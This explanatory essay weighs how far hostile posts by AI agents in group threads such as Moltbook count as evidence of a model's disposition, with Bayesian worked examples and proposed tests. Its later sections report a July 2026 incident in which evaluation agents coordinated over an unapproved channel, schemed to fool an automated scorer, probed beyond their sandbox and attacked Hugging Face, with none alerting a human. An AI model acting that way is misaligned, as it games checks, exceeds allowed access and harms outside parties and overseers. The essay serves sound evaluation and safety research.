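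Hostile posts could have a lasting effect if developers later trained models on them. Brach and colleagues tested this by further training Qwen2.5 14B on their collection of Moltbook posts at three strengths. This did harm, but no more clearly than training on the same amount of human Reddit text. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1% after training on Moltbook text, and to about 21% after Reddit text. A judge model's ratings of how well aligned the answers were fell from 93 out of 100 to as low as 80 after Moltbook text and 75 after Reddit text.

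### Upvotes and declared personas

One finding seems to contradict the evidence that agents ignored feedback. Feng and colleagues compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the personas in their public profiles, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents moved further from their persona. Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards pulled agents away from their stated identity. If so, an audience that rewarded shocking posts might draw a mild agent toward hostility.

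Their comparison does not control for the passage of time. In a separate analysis, agents' similarity to their personas declined steadily over the first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, whatever votes they received. This is probably because many agents began by introducing themselves, which closely matches a profile, and then wrote about other things. The burst of token-trading posts in February would widen the gap further. Li, Li and Zhou's shuffling test better isolates the effect of votes, because it keeps each agent's changes over time and breaks only the link to its scores. That test showed no effect, so drift over time better explains most of the fall.

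Personas also predicted little to begin with. Feng and colleagues set a threshold that only 5% of random pairings of one agent's persona with another agent's content would exceed. When they paired content with its own author's persona, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded it. If an agent moves away from a profile that never described its posts well, that is weak evidence that its character changed, and the direction of the movement is unknown. None of these measurements shows agents becoming more hostile.

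### What public records leave out

A claim about a model's disposition needs to specify the model and a range of situations, and Moltbook's data usually provide neither. The fields Feng and colleagues list for their dataset include each agent's public profile, vote history and owner's account on X, but not the model that wrote the posts. Hostile posts from a hundred agents could come from one model or a dozen, and an account could switch models at any time.

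The instructions are mostly hidden too. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a private file named SOUL.md, which may not match the public profile. Moltbook adds its own instructions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site to identify six changes to them in 40 days of data. Hard limits on posting changed behavior immediately, but advice such as "stay on topic" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist that agents carried out. A change in the network's mood could therefore come from an edit to the instructions.

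Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for AI agents with about 65,000 accounts, would remove part of this uncertainty. Li, Li and Zhou say it runs on preset models, so in principle its posts could be compared by model. Researchers would still need to know each character's instructions before they could attribute a hostile post to the model.

The solo baseline is also missing, because rerunning an agent without the thread requires its model, instructions and stored memory. Researchers could obtain all three by registering their own agents on a public network and recording everything those agents read. They could then rerun the agents at each hostile reply, with the hostile posts removed, and measure how often they still replied with hostility.

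## Calculating how far to discount group talk

Even without a solo baseline, a reader can still estimate how much a hostile post should count against the model by explicitly assuming values for the missing figures.

The hypothesis is that a model is disposed to hostility, in the sense that it sometimes writes hostile messages when nobody has provoked it. (Whether hostility that appears only in heated threads is also a disposition is a separate dispute.) Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, needs three inputs. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether models revise their own probabilities rationally, calls them the prior, the likelihood and the alternative likelihood. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the alternative likelihood is the chance of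 seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Dividing the likelihood by the alternative likelihood gives the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

### The same words, alone and in a group

Every input in this table is an assumption, chosen to show how the calculation works. Nobody has measured these rates for any model.

| | Hostile statement made alone | Hostile statement in a group thread |
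|---|---|---|
| Assumed prior | 1% | 1% |
| Assumed chance if the model is disposed | 20% | 60% |
| Assumed chance if it is not | 0.1% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 200 | 3 |
| Probability afterwards | 67% | 3% |

A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The solo statement multiplies those odds by 200, giving 200 to 99, or a probability of 200/299 (67%). The group statement multiplies them by 3, giving 3 to 99, or a probability of 3/102 (2.9%). The group statement is much weaker evidence, even though a disposed model is three times as likely to produce it as the solo one, because under these assumptions a harmless model often produces it too.

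The assumed 20% for harmless models in groups is not far-fetched. Feng and colleagues classed 25.9% of the replies to hostile early comments on Moltbook as conflict, although those replies came from an unknown mix of models and operators.

The result for the solo statement depends heavily on the 0.1% rate at which harmless models make such statements alone. If that rate were 1%, the ratio would be 20 and the probability 17%. The prior also matters. With a prior of 10%, the solo statement would raise the probability to 96% and the group statement to 25%, so a reader who already has good reason to suspect a model should not ignore what it writes in groups.

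Human authorship weakens the solo statement further. Suppose that in a fraction h of transcripts a person wrote the hostile text, whatever the model's disposition. If p₁ and p₀ are the model's own rates when it is disposed and when it is not, the ratio becomes

[h + (1 − h)p₁] / [h + (1 − h)p₀]

With h at 5%, the solo ratio falls from 200 to 4.7 and the probability from 67% to 4.5%, while the group ratio falls only from 3 to 2.6. The ratio from a single post can never exceed 1/h, here 20, however rarely a harmless model would write such a post. This matters for Moltbook, where outsiders could post as any agent for a time.

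### Ten copies in one thread

Suppose that ten copies of the model all turn hostile in one thread. If each copy's behavior were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds by 3, giving a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The probability would rise from 1% to 99.8%.

But the copies are not independent, because they read one another's posts and share the same weights. If a harmless model treats a title such as "AI manifesto" as an invitation to write science fiction, all ten copies will probably do so.

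Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which bears the name of Leslie Kish. If every pair among n observations has the same correlation ρ, the observations carry as much information about their average as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With an assumed correlation ρ of 0.9, ten copies count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent witnesses. Raising the ratio of 3 to the power 1.1 gives 3.3, so the probability stays near 3%. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number of witnesses cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.11 here.

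Researchers already use the formula for panels of models that grade other systems' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The models never saw one another's answers, so correlation can be substantial even without conversation.

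Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. These three were right more often, but they tended to be wrong at the same time.

Copies that have talked to one another may be less correlated than the assumed 0.9. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put eight copies of a Qwen3 model through 30 rounds of paired conversations about a budget. Each copy answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The correlation in how far answers moved between copies in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless conclude that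 a group of any size that has interacted should count as one observation.

The table shows what each of these correlations would imply for ten hostile posts in one thread, again assuming a prior of 1% and a ratio of 3.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Effective number | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent witnesses | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.13 | Zheng and colleagues, highest value | 4.6 | 61% |
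| 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues, ten open judges | 3.5 | 31% |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 2.2 | 10% |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges | 1.7 | 6% |
| 0.90 | Assumed | 1.1 | 3% |

None of the measured figures concerns hostility. Grading errors and questionnaire answers are private, whereas agents in a thread can see earlier posts, which should raise the correlation. But 0.9 is only a guess, and the conclusion would be very different if the true figure were 0.2.

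The shortcut is also approximate, because Kish's formula describes the precision of an average and does not justify using the effective number as a power of the likelihood ratio. Hossain and colleagues warn that their figure of 3.5 summarises lost information and does not mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

Two exact models show how far off the shortcut can be. In one, a shared trigger in the thread sets the tone for all ten copies in a fraction ρ of threads, and the copies act independently in the rest. In the other, the chance of a hostile post varies from thread to thread according to a beta distribution. In both, the correlation between any two copies is ρ. When ρ is 0.9, the models give 2.9% and 3.3%, close to the shortcut's result. When ρ is 0.13, the shared-trigger model gives 3% and the beta model gives 54%, while the shortcut gives 61%.

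The correlation between posts can't by itself settle how much a unanimous thread is worth as evidence. Ten hostile posts out of ten are the extreme case, and if a shared trigger can produce them all at once, it will account for nearly all the unanimous threads, even if such triggers are uncommon. Hossain and colleagues similarly note that when judges' errors are concentrated in a subgroup, majority decisions can become less reliable while the measured correlation falls.

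The safest course is to count each thread once. Suppose someone starts ten threads with different titles, and the model turns hostile in six of them. Under the assumed rates of 60% and 20%, each hostile thread multiplies the odds by 3 (60/20) and each calm one halves them (40/80). The combined ratio is 3⁶ × (1/2)⁴, or about 46, which raises the probability to 32%. This is better evidence than ten posts in one thread, provided the person reports all ten threads.

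### Posts that people chose because they were shocking

Readers usually see a hostile post because somebody picked it out. Assume that harmless models write a particular kind of shocking post once in 100,000 posts. A network with a million posts will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains at least one is 99.995%. If the network ran on a hostile model, the chance would be practically 100%. The likelihood ratio for "somebody found such a post" is therefore almost 1, and a 1% prior that the model is hostile stays at about 1%.

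How strongly a post counts as evidence depends on how it was found. Suppose a disposed model would write such a post once in every 1,000 posts. If a researcher drew one post at random and it was of this kind, the likelihood ratio would be 100 and the probability would rise to 50%. The same post would be almost no evidence if it surfaced because thousands of users were looking for something alarming to share.

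Counting such posts can recover some of the lost information. Under the same assumptions, harmless models would write about ten in a million posts and disposed models about 1,000, so a full count would separate them easily. Researchers would still have to exclude posts that people wrote or ordered and, on a network with many models, establish which model wrote each post.

Researchers face the same temptation, since a vivid transcript makes a better illustration than a dull one. Zheng and colleagues avoided it by using a fixed rule to choose their printed example. They took the run whose result was closest to the average for its condition, then the agent closest to the average for that run.

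### Why calm talk does not clear a model

Group talk can also hide hostility. An agent may go along with a civil majority, as agents often do with other kinds of majorities, or it may leave the thread, as most agents on Moltbook did. If a model disposed to hostility writes something hostile in 2% of polite threads, and a harmless model does so in 0.1%, then a calm thread has a likelihood ratio of 98/99.9, or 0.98, which barely changes the odds that the model is disposed to hostility.

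Twenty calm threads of this kind would lower the probability from 1% to only 0.7%. Twenty calm solo transcripts would lower it to about 0.01%, because a model with the disposition would have had a 20% chance of showing it in each one. A developer's report that its agents have worked together politely for a month is therefore much less reassuring than one would expect from the number of messages.

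Under the same assumptions, a hostile post is much stronger evidence in a polite thread than in a heated one. In the polite thread, the ratio is 2/0.1, or 20, which would raise the probability to 17%. The discount for group talk should therefore depend on what the other agents were doing.

The solo figure of 0.01% assumes that the twenty transcripts are independent, which would be wrong if they all came from the same prompt. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas to 25 models and sampled 20 answers from each model for each dilemma. Even on dilemmas where people were evenly split, a model's answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. If hostility is similarly consistent, a model will be hostile almost every time on some prompts and almost never on others. Twenty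 runs of one prompt would then provide little more evidence than one run, so the twenty transcripts should come from twenty different situations.

### Tests that would replace the assumptions

An evaluator with access to the model could replace the assumed figures with measured ones. The most basic test is the solo baseline, which uses the same prompt with no peers. It needs many runs because the solo calculation depends on a rate as low as 0.1%. If none of n runs is hostile, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. That limit is about 10% for 30 runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

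Zheng and colleagues also gave some copies the same private brief and number of turns as the group but had them reason alone, so that the solo baseline matched the group in length. The table shows the total change in their questionnaire answers across five personality traits, in two scenarios with different budgets.

| Condition | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only, no further writing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
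| Brief and solitary writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation clearly moved the answers more than the brief alone did, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the drift to interaction. But writing without a partner reproduced about three quarters of that difference, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant in either scenario. On this evidence, most of the change comes from writing a great deal, though a partner may add something.

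An evaluator can see how much the peers' hostility contributed to the model's replies by rewriting the peers' messages in a neutral tone and letting the model reply again, with the same title, instructions and number of messages. One replay is not enough, because a chance remark early in a thread can send it in a different direction. To account for this, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with identical settings and different random seeds, then compared the results with 30 separate periods of real activity on Voat, a Reddit-like site. An evaluator could also run the original thread and its neutral version repeatedly with different seeds and compare the two sets of outcomes.

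Changing the partner models tests whether the hostility comes from the model or from its partners. If a model turns hostile with every partner, it is the likelier source. But the partners need to be truly different from one another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from rival companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another, whereas the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A good set of partners would therefore differ in capability as well as developer.

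After the thread, the evaluator can question the model privately, as the conformity experiments did, to see whether it keeps the hostile tone. The questions should also cover subjects the thread never touched, to see whether the hostility has spread. Zheng and colleagues found that conversation had a small effect on answers to unrelated personality questions, changing them by about 0.18 points per trait more than the brief alone did. The direction depended on the scenario, as agreeableness fell after the workforce discussions, while extraversion and neuroticism rose after the discussions of community grants. Neither discussion was hostile, so the effect of a hostile one has yet to be measured.

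Finally, the evaluator can give the model an ordinary task after a hostile thread. The task might let it delete a rival's files or withhold help from a person, without instructing it to do either. The evaluator would then compare how often the model does harm after hostile threads and after neutral ones. Harmful talk can be much more common than harmful action, as it was among the agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues infected with hostile goals.

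Even a full set of results would not directly supply the 60% and 20% in the calculation. Those are rates for models already known to be disposed or harmless, so an evaluator needs reference models. The evaluator could instruct one model to be hostile, train another to be hostile, and run both through the same threads as an ordinary model. Neither would perfectly represent a model that became hostile by accident, but either would be better than a guess.

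The test results are not independent either, since they all concern one model, and multiplying five likelihood ratios would repeat the mistake of treating the ten copies as independent. Disagreement between the tests is still informative. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) borrows a set of checks from economists who estimate the value of things that have no market price. One check is whether different ways of asking lead to the same answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for a policy to improve water quality at every tax level, up to $3,000 a year, but when asked to name the highest acceptable tax, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. Someone who had used only one format would have been confident in an answer that was quite possibly wrong.

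Alexander and Kling's other checks are easy to apply to hostility. A model's answers should stay consistent when a question is repeated, and they should respond to what ought to matter, such as whether a provocation occurred. A model might also behave differently when it believes the consequences are real. Passing these checks shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. Alexander and Kling did not test whether a model's words match its actions, and they leave that to evaluations in which models act.

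### Self-reports and measured propensities

The private question can mislead because a model may describe itself inaccurately. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this by turning statements from psychological questionnaires, such as those that measure impulsiveness, into realistic requests for advice with two opposite courses of action. They compared how strongly a model agreed with the statements to how often it recommended the matching action, using only dilemmas on which people were divided.

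All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model's self-rating also did not reliably predict how impulsive its advice was compared with other models' advice. If hostility works in the same way, a model's private denial that it is hostile to people has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because hostile and harmless models would both give it. A private admission of hostility might be no more informative, especially if the model still has the hostile thread in its context.

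Self-reports can sometimes be useful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful through training and whose self-descriptions changed when later training corrected them. The two findings may be compatible. Training that makes a model broadly harmful could change it enough to affect its self-description, while the differences between ordinary models may be too small or too dependent on the situation to do so. Impulsive advice is also a subtler trait than open malice. Asking a model about itself in private might therefore detect severe corruption but miss mild hostility.

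Measuring choices avoids relying on what a model says about itself. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word "propensity" for a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way and place each model at a level θ on a scale that runs from about −3 to +3. Unlike an ability, a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. Each task therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance that the model chooses well is

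P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply the chance falls at the limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 midway between them. In one of the researchers' examples, a model chooses between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, and the limits on risk aversion are −3 and 1. With the basic slope set to 1, a model with a risk aversion θ of −1 always picks the second option, a model with a θ of 1 picks it about 54% of the time, and a more risk-averse model with a θ of 2 picks it about 17% of the time. The researchers can estimate a model's θ from its choices on about 250 such questions.

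The study tested twelve models, each with no system prompt and with seven prompts ranging from a strong bias in one direction to a strong bias in the other. In most cases the measured level had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompt. A prompt can move a propensity most of the way along the scale, which is a reason for caution when reading posts by agents with hidden instructions. The levels without a prompt also differed widely. Llama 3.2 was extremely willing to take risks, at −2.79, while several others were close to neutral.

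The estimates had some predictive value beyond the tests that produced them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from the abilities the question requires and then from those abilities plus the propensities it involves. Adding propensities raised the program's score by 0.019 on benchmarks it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was statistically significant but small, and there was no clear gain on benchmarks the program had seen.

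None of their four propensities is close to hostility. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28, including agreeableness, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and conformity. It provides scoring guides and 8,376 model-written questions, but does not estimate the level of any AI system. A second model, which had not seen the intended limits for each question, reproduced both exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level of both for 83.2%. Agreement was weakest for psychopathy, where it would matter most here, with only 6.2% exact matches. The conformity set has just 48 questions.

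Both teams leave conversations for later work. Evaluators could adapt the method by estimating θ for agreeableness or psychopathy at the start of a thread and again after ten and twenty turns, once with hostile peers, once with neutral peers and once with the model writing alone. The difference between the hostile and neutral threads would measure the effect of hostile peers on the same scale as the model's starting level, showing whether they move it by a tenth of a point or by two points.

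## The case against a heavy discount

The calculation that gives a hostile group post so little weight tests only whether the model sometimes writes hostile messages unprovoked. Even if the arithmetic is right, that hypothesis may be too narrow, because operators now run many models alongside other agents, where provocation may be common. This objection has several versions, which can be tested against a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company.

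### Hostility that appears only in company

A model that writes hostile messages only among hostile peers has a conditional disposition, a tendency that shows only under a stated condition. On Choi's view of the styrofoam dish, such a tendency is as real as one that shows everywhere. A man who is gentle at home but joins in whenever a crowd turns violent has a real tendency to violence, and a football club would be right to ban him.

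How much it matters depends on how often the condition holds. If g is the share of a model's conversations that take place in groups, then

hostile share of all conversations = (1 − g) × rate alone + g × rate in groups

The discount calculation assumed that a harmless model writes something hostile in 0.1% of solo conversations and 20% of group threads. At those rates, group threads account for as many hostile conversations as solo use when about one conversation in 200 is in a group. If half of them are, the "harmless" model is hostile in about 10% of its conversations. The label fits the question the calculation was meant to answer, but it would badly mislead an operator who planned to run the model on a forum.

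The situation doesn't fully explain how a model behaves with other agents either. Under the same instructions, long conversations between two copies of the same model end differently depending on the model, so the behavior partly reflects the model itself.

A defender of the discount can accept all this and reply that hostility among hostile peers shows what the model does in such groups, but not what it pursues alone. If the hostility depends on peers, an operator can probably reduce it by filtering hostile messages, shortening threads or keeping the model off open forums. If the model pursues hostile aims wherever it runs, those measures won't be enough, and the developer has to retrain or withdraw it. The discount keeps a developer from withdrawing a model when the evidence only supports keeping it out of hostile threads.

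But the reply goes too far if it treats solo behavior as the model's real character, because a solo test has a context too. Somebody chose its instructions and its question. The discount is best understood as an adjustment for applying a conclusion from one setting to another. A reader who only wants to know about heated threads still has to allow for human authorship and for people selecting the most shocking posts, but not for the presence of peers.

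### When the group is what an operator deploys

If an operator deploys fifty agents that talk to one another, their joint behavior is what affects everyone else. Flint, Baronchelli and colleagues found that populations could settle on words their members had not favored, and De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck on a position opposite to their model's lean. Both teams conclude that testing models one at a time is not enough. "You cannot understand a traffic jam by studying one car," says Andrea Baronchelli in Quadir's account for City St George's, University of London. Baronchelli adds that testing a single group size isn't enough either, because some effects appear only in groups above a certain size. Ariel Flint, first author of the study with Baronchelli, sees no reason why collusion or deception should be exempt. That is a conjecture, since the agents in that study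 only chose between two words.

The discount could also mislead, because the same correlation that makes ten copies in one thread count as roughly one independent observation raises the chance that they all turn hostile together. If each copy has a 20% chance of turning hostile and the copies are independent, all ten will turn hostile in about one thread in ten million. If a shared trigger moves them together, all ten will do so in one thread in five. A thread can therefore be weak evidence about the model and still reveal a serious danger.

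The reply is that this argument changes the question from one model's dispositions to a whole system's risk. A developer needs to know about the model when deciding whether to release it, retrain it or prefer it to another, because customers will put it into many systems that the developer never sees. An operator needs to know about the system when deciding how many agents to run, what they may access and who watches them. What the operator learns about one arrangement may not hold if the number of agents, the instructions or one of the models changes. So a hostile thread can be good evidence that a forum is unsafe but poor evidence that the model behind most of its posts is malicious.

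Quadir goes further and writes that no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal what a group does. Flint and colleagues' own simulations suggest otherwise for simple settings, since they predicted a population's behavior from one model's choices. This connects the two questions, because someone who measures enough of a model's responses to different situations can predict what the group does. But nobody can list every state that agents might reach while working for days with tools, so their operator still has to test the group itself.

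### Played roles and real actions

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that people should think of a chatbot as playing a character. In one example, a game of twenty questions, the model says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user then regenerates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The model never settled on one object before the final reply, which drew one from the many still possible.

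Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the same is true of characters. The text so far narrows who could plausibly be speaking, and the model continues as one of those speakers. A forum thread titled as an AI manifesto narrows the range to rebellious machines, which are common in fiction. On this account, the model can write hostile words without a hostile aim. This is close to Kahn's explanation of the talk on Moltbook, and it supports a heavy discount.

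The idea that an agent is only playing a part gives much less reassurance once the agent has tools. Shanahan and colleagues themselves note that someone whom a chatbot deceives into sending real money gets little comfort from learning that it was playing a part. The same process produces an agent's words and its commands, and the software executes the commands whether or not the model issued them in character. An agent playing a rebel on a forum can only post, but the same agent with access to a company's files may play the part by deleting them.

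How often a role carries over into action has to be measured. Among the agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues infected with hostile goals, harmful action was much rarer than harmful talk, but it still occurred in one of 20 trials, which is a high rate for a system that runs all day.

Another weakness of the role-play account is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict something that a rival account doesn't. One possible prediction is that a role lasts only as long as its cues. If a hostile thread supplied the role, removing the thread should remove the hostility, whereas a model with a hostile aim would pursue it in other settings and try new means when one failed.

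### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR evaluates AI models, and its two investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

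Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and roughly 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

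### What the messages predicted

The tone of the messages gave little warning. Of the roughly 70,000 messages that METR could sort by content, 53% shared information or ideas and 27% were questions or requests. METR did not score them for hostility, and it found some quarrels, mostly over agents overwriting one another's work. But the messages it prints are largely terse technical notes with offers of help and thanks. A hostility classifier like those researchers ran on Moltbook would probably have flagged very few of them.

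The content of the messages, by contrast, gave plenty of warning. Agents were discussing how to cheat on their tasks within hours of the first message, and by 10 July most messages concerned ways of fooling the automated scorer. The attack grew rapidly the next day. OpenAI describes an earlier missed chance in its technical report. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

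Someone who discounts group talk because it is dramatic should not also discount plans. The presence of peers makes it harder to tell from a manifesto what a single model is like. But when agents share a plan and have the means to carry it out, the plan is evidence about what the group is about to do, and the presence of peers makes the group more likely to do it.

Group membership also predicted which agents would join the attack. The table shows the share that joined, counted over different sets of agents. The first figure assumes at least 20,000 agents, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" allows.

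| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents in the evaluation | at most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% |

The agents on the board were not a random sample, so the table is weaker evidence of a conditional disposition than it looks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task therefore came up there about 47 times as often as a solved one. Most agents on the board were stuck and had already looked for a way around the rules. The table can't separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of being among other agents.

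### The motives METR found

METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent reasons for joining. Most of the 100 had several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
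| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program that they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help peers or the collective | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the attack as an offshoot of the effort to cheat, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and under either one the agents were trying to pass a test, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

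None of the reasons involves hostility toward Hugging Face or people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's postmortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR also found that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, though they put great effort into deceiving the scorer.

These findings rest on weaker evidence than the table suggests. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read transcripts that were too long for people to read. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so its account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behavior.

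The agents' behavior is troubling even on a charitable reading, because many of them recognized that the attack went beyond their task. Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, though one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed it complied with the veto. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

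The incident therefore undercuts the assumption that hostile talk is what evaluators should look for. An evaluator could discount hostile posts by exactly the right amount and still learn nothing about this type of danger, in which agents cooperate politely toward a bad end. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers the incident "a major warning shot".

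Role-play explains some of the agents' vocabulary, but it isn't needed to explain the attack. One agent, asked to sacrifice its own task for the others, reasoned that "We should obey collective", which sounds like a line from a part. But the agents attacked without needing a hostile character written into their instructions. They had an assigned goal and spent days inventing new ways to reach it, as one would expect if they were pursuing an aim rather than playing a passing role.

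### Whether a lone agent would have done the same

METR also reports no baseline experiment with lone agents, because it could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The two reports contain indirect evidence, but it points one way on an agent's willingness to attack and the other way on its ability to attack.

The best evidence on willingness is from 8 May, four days before the first message OpenAI describes between its agents. An agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on web pages it could not reach. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried to break through the restriction and failed. OpenAI also found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over one training run and sometimes earned a reward. The research model probably came to the evaluation already inclined to exceed its limits when stuck, even without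 peers to encourage it.

Peers do seem to have affected some decisions. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another was reluctant to give up its remaining budget for an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. After a peer pressed it to honor its earlier promise, it cited fairness and apparently went ahead.

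On 11 July, after one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents may have been conforming, or each may have separately judged the attack worthwhile once it looked likely to work. Only 21 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave helping others as a reason.

METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar skill probably could not have reached alone. A lone agent could not have run some of the experiments, because they needed one agent to risk wrecking its own run while others read the result. METR adds that the difficulty of these steps is hard to judge without further tests. The group also failed at its main goal, since it never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

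Most likely, a lone agent would have tried to cheat and might well have probed systems outside its task, but would not have carried out an attack on this scale. If so, testing the model alone on impossible tasks could have revealed its tendency to break out of its limits, but only a test of many agents together could have shown how far they would get.

The model's instructions and software also mattered, not only the presence of other agents. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and "could" suggests that the figure is a best case. Even so, the result shows that a verdict from an unguarded evaluation, like one from a forum, may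 not apply to a model's ordinary use.

Like ten copies in one thread, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation of the model than to 700. Separate incidents are much better evidence of a general tendency to break rules to finish a task than the number of attackers on one message board. OpenAI's report describes agents going beyond their limits in May and June as well, in different runs and on different tasks. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR itself has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents, and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how those motives arose in training and deployment.

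Outside evaluators can't rerun the research model, but they could test GPT-5.6 Sol in a sealed copy of the environment. One set of agents would get impossible tasks and no contact with other agents. A second set would get the same tasks and a saved copy of the peers' messages, with nobody to reply. Comparing how often each set attacked a mock outside system would show how much the messages add to a single agent's willingness to attack. Giving one agent a whole team's computing budget would show whether the group's reach came from the number of agents or the amount of work. GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about one in 20 of the July agents, so the results would be at best a guide to the research model.
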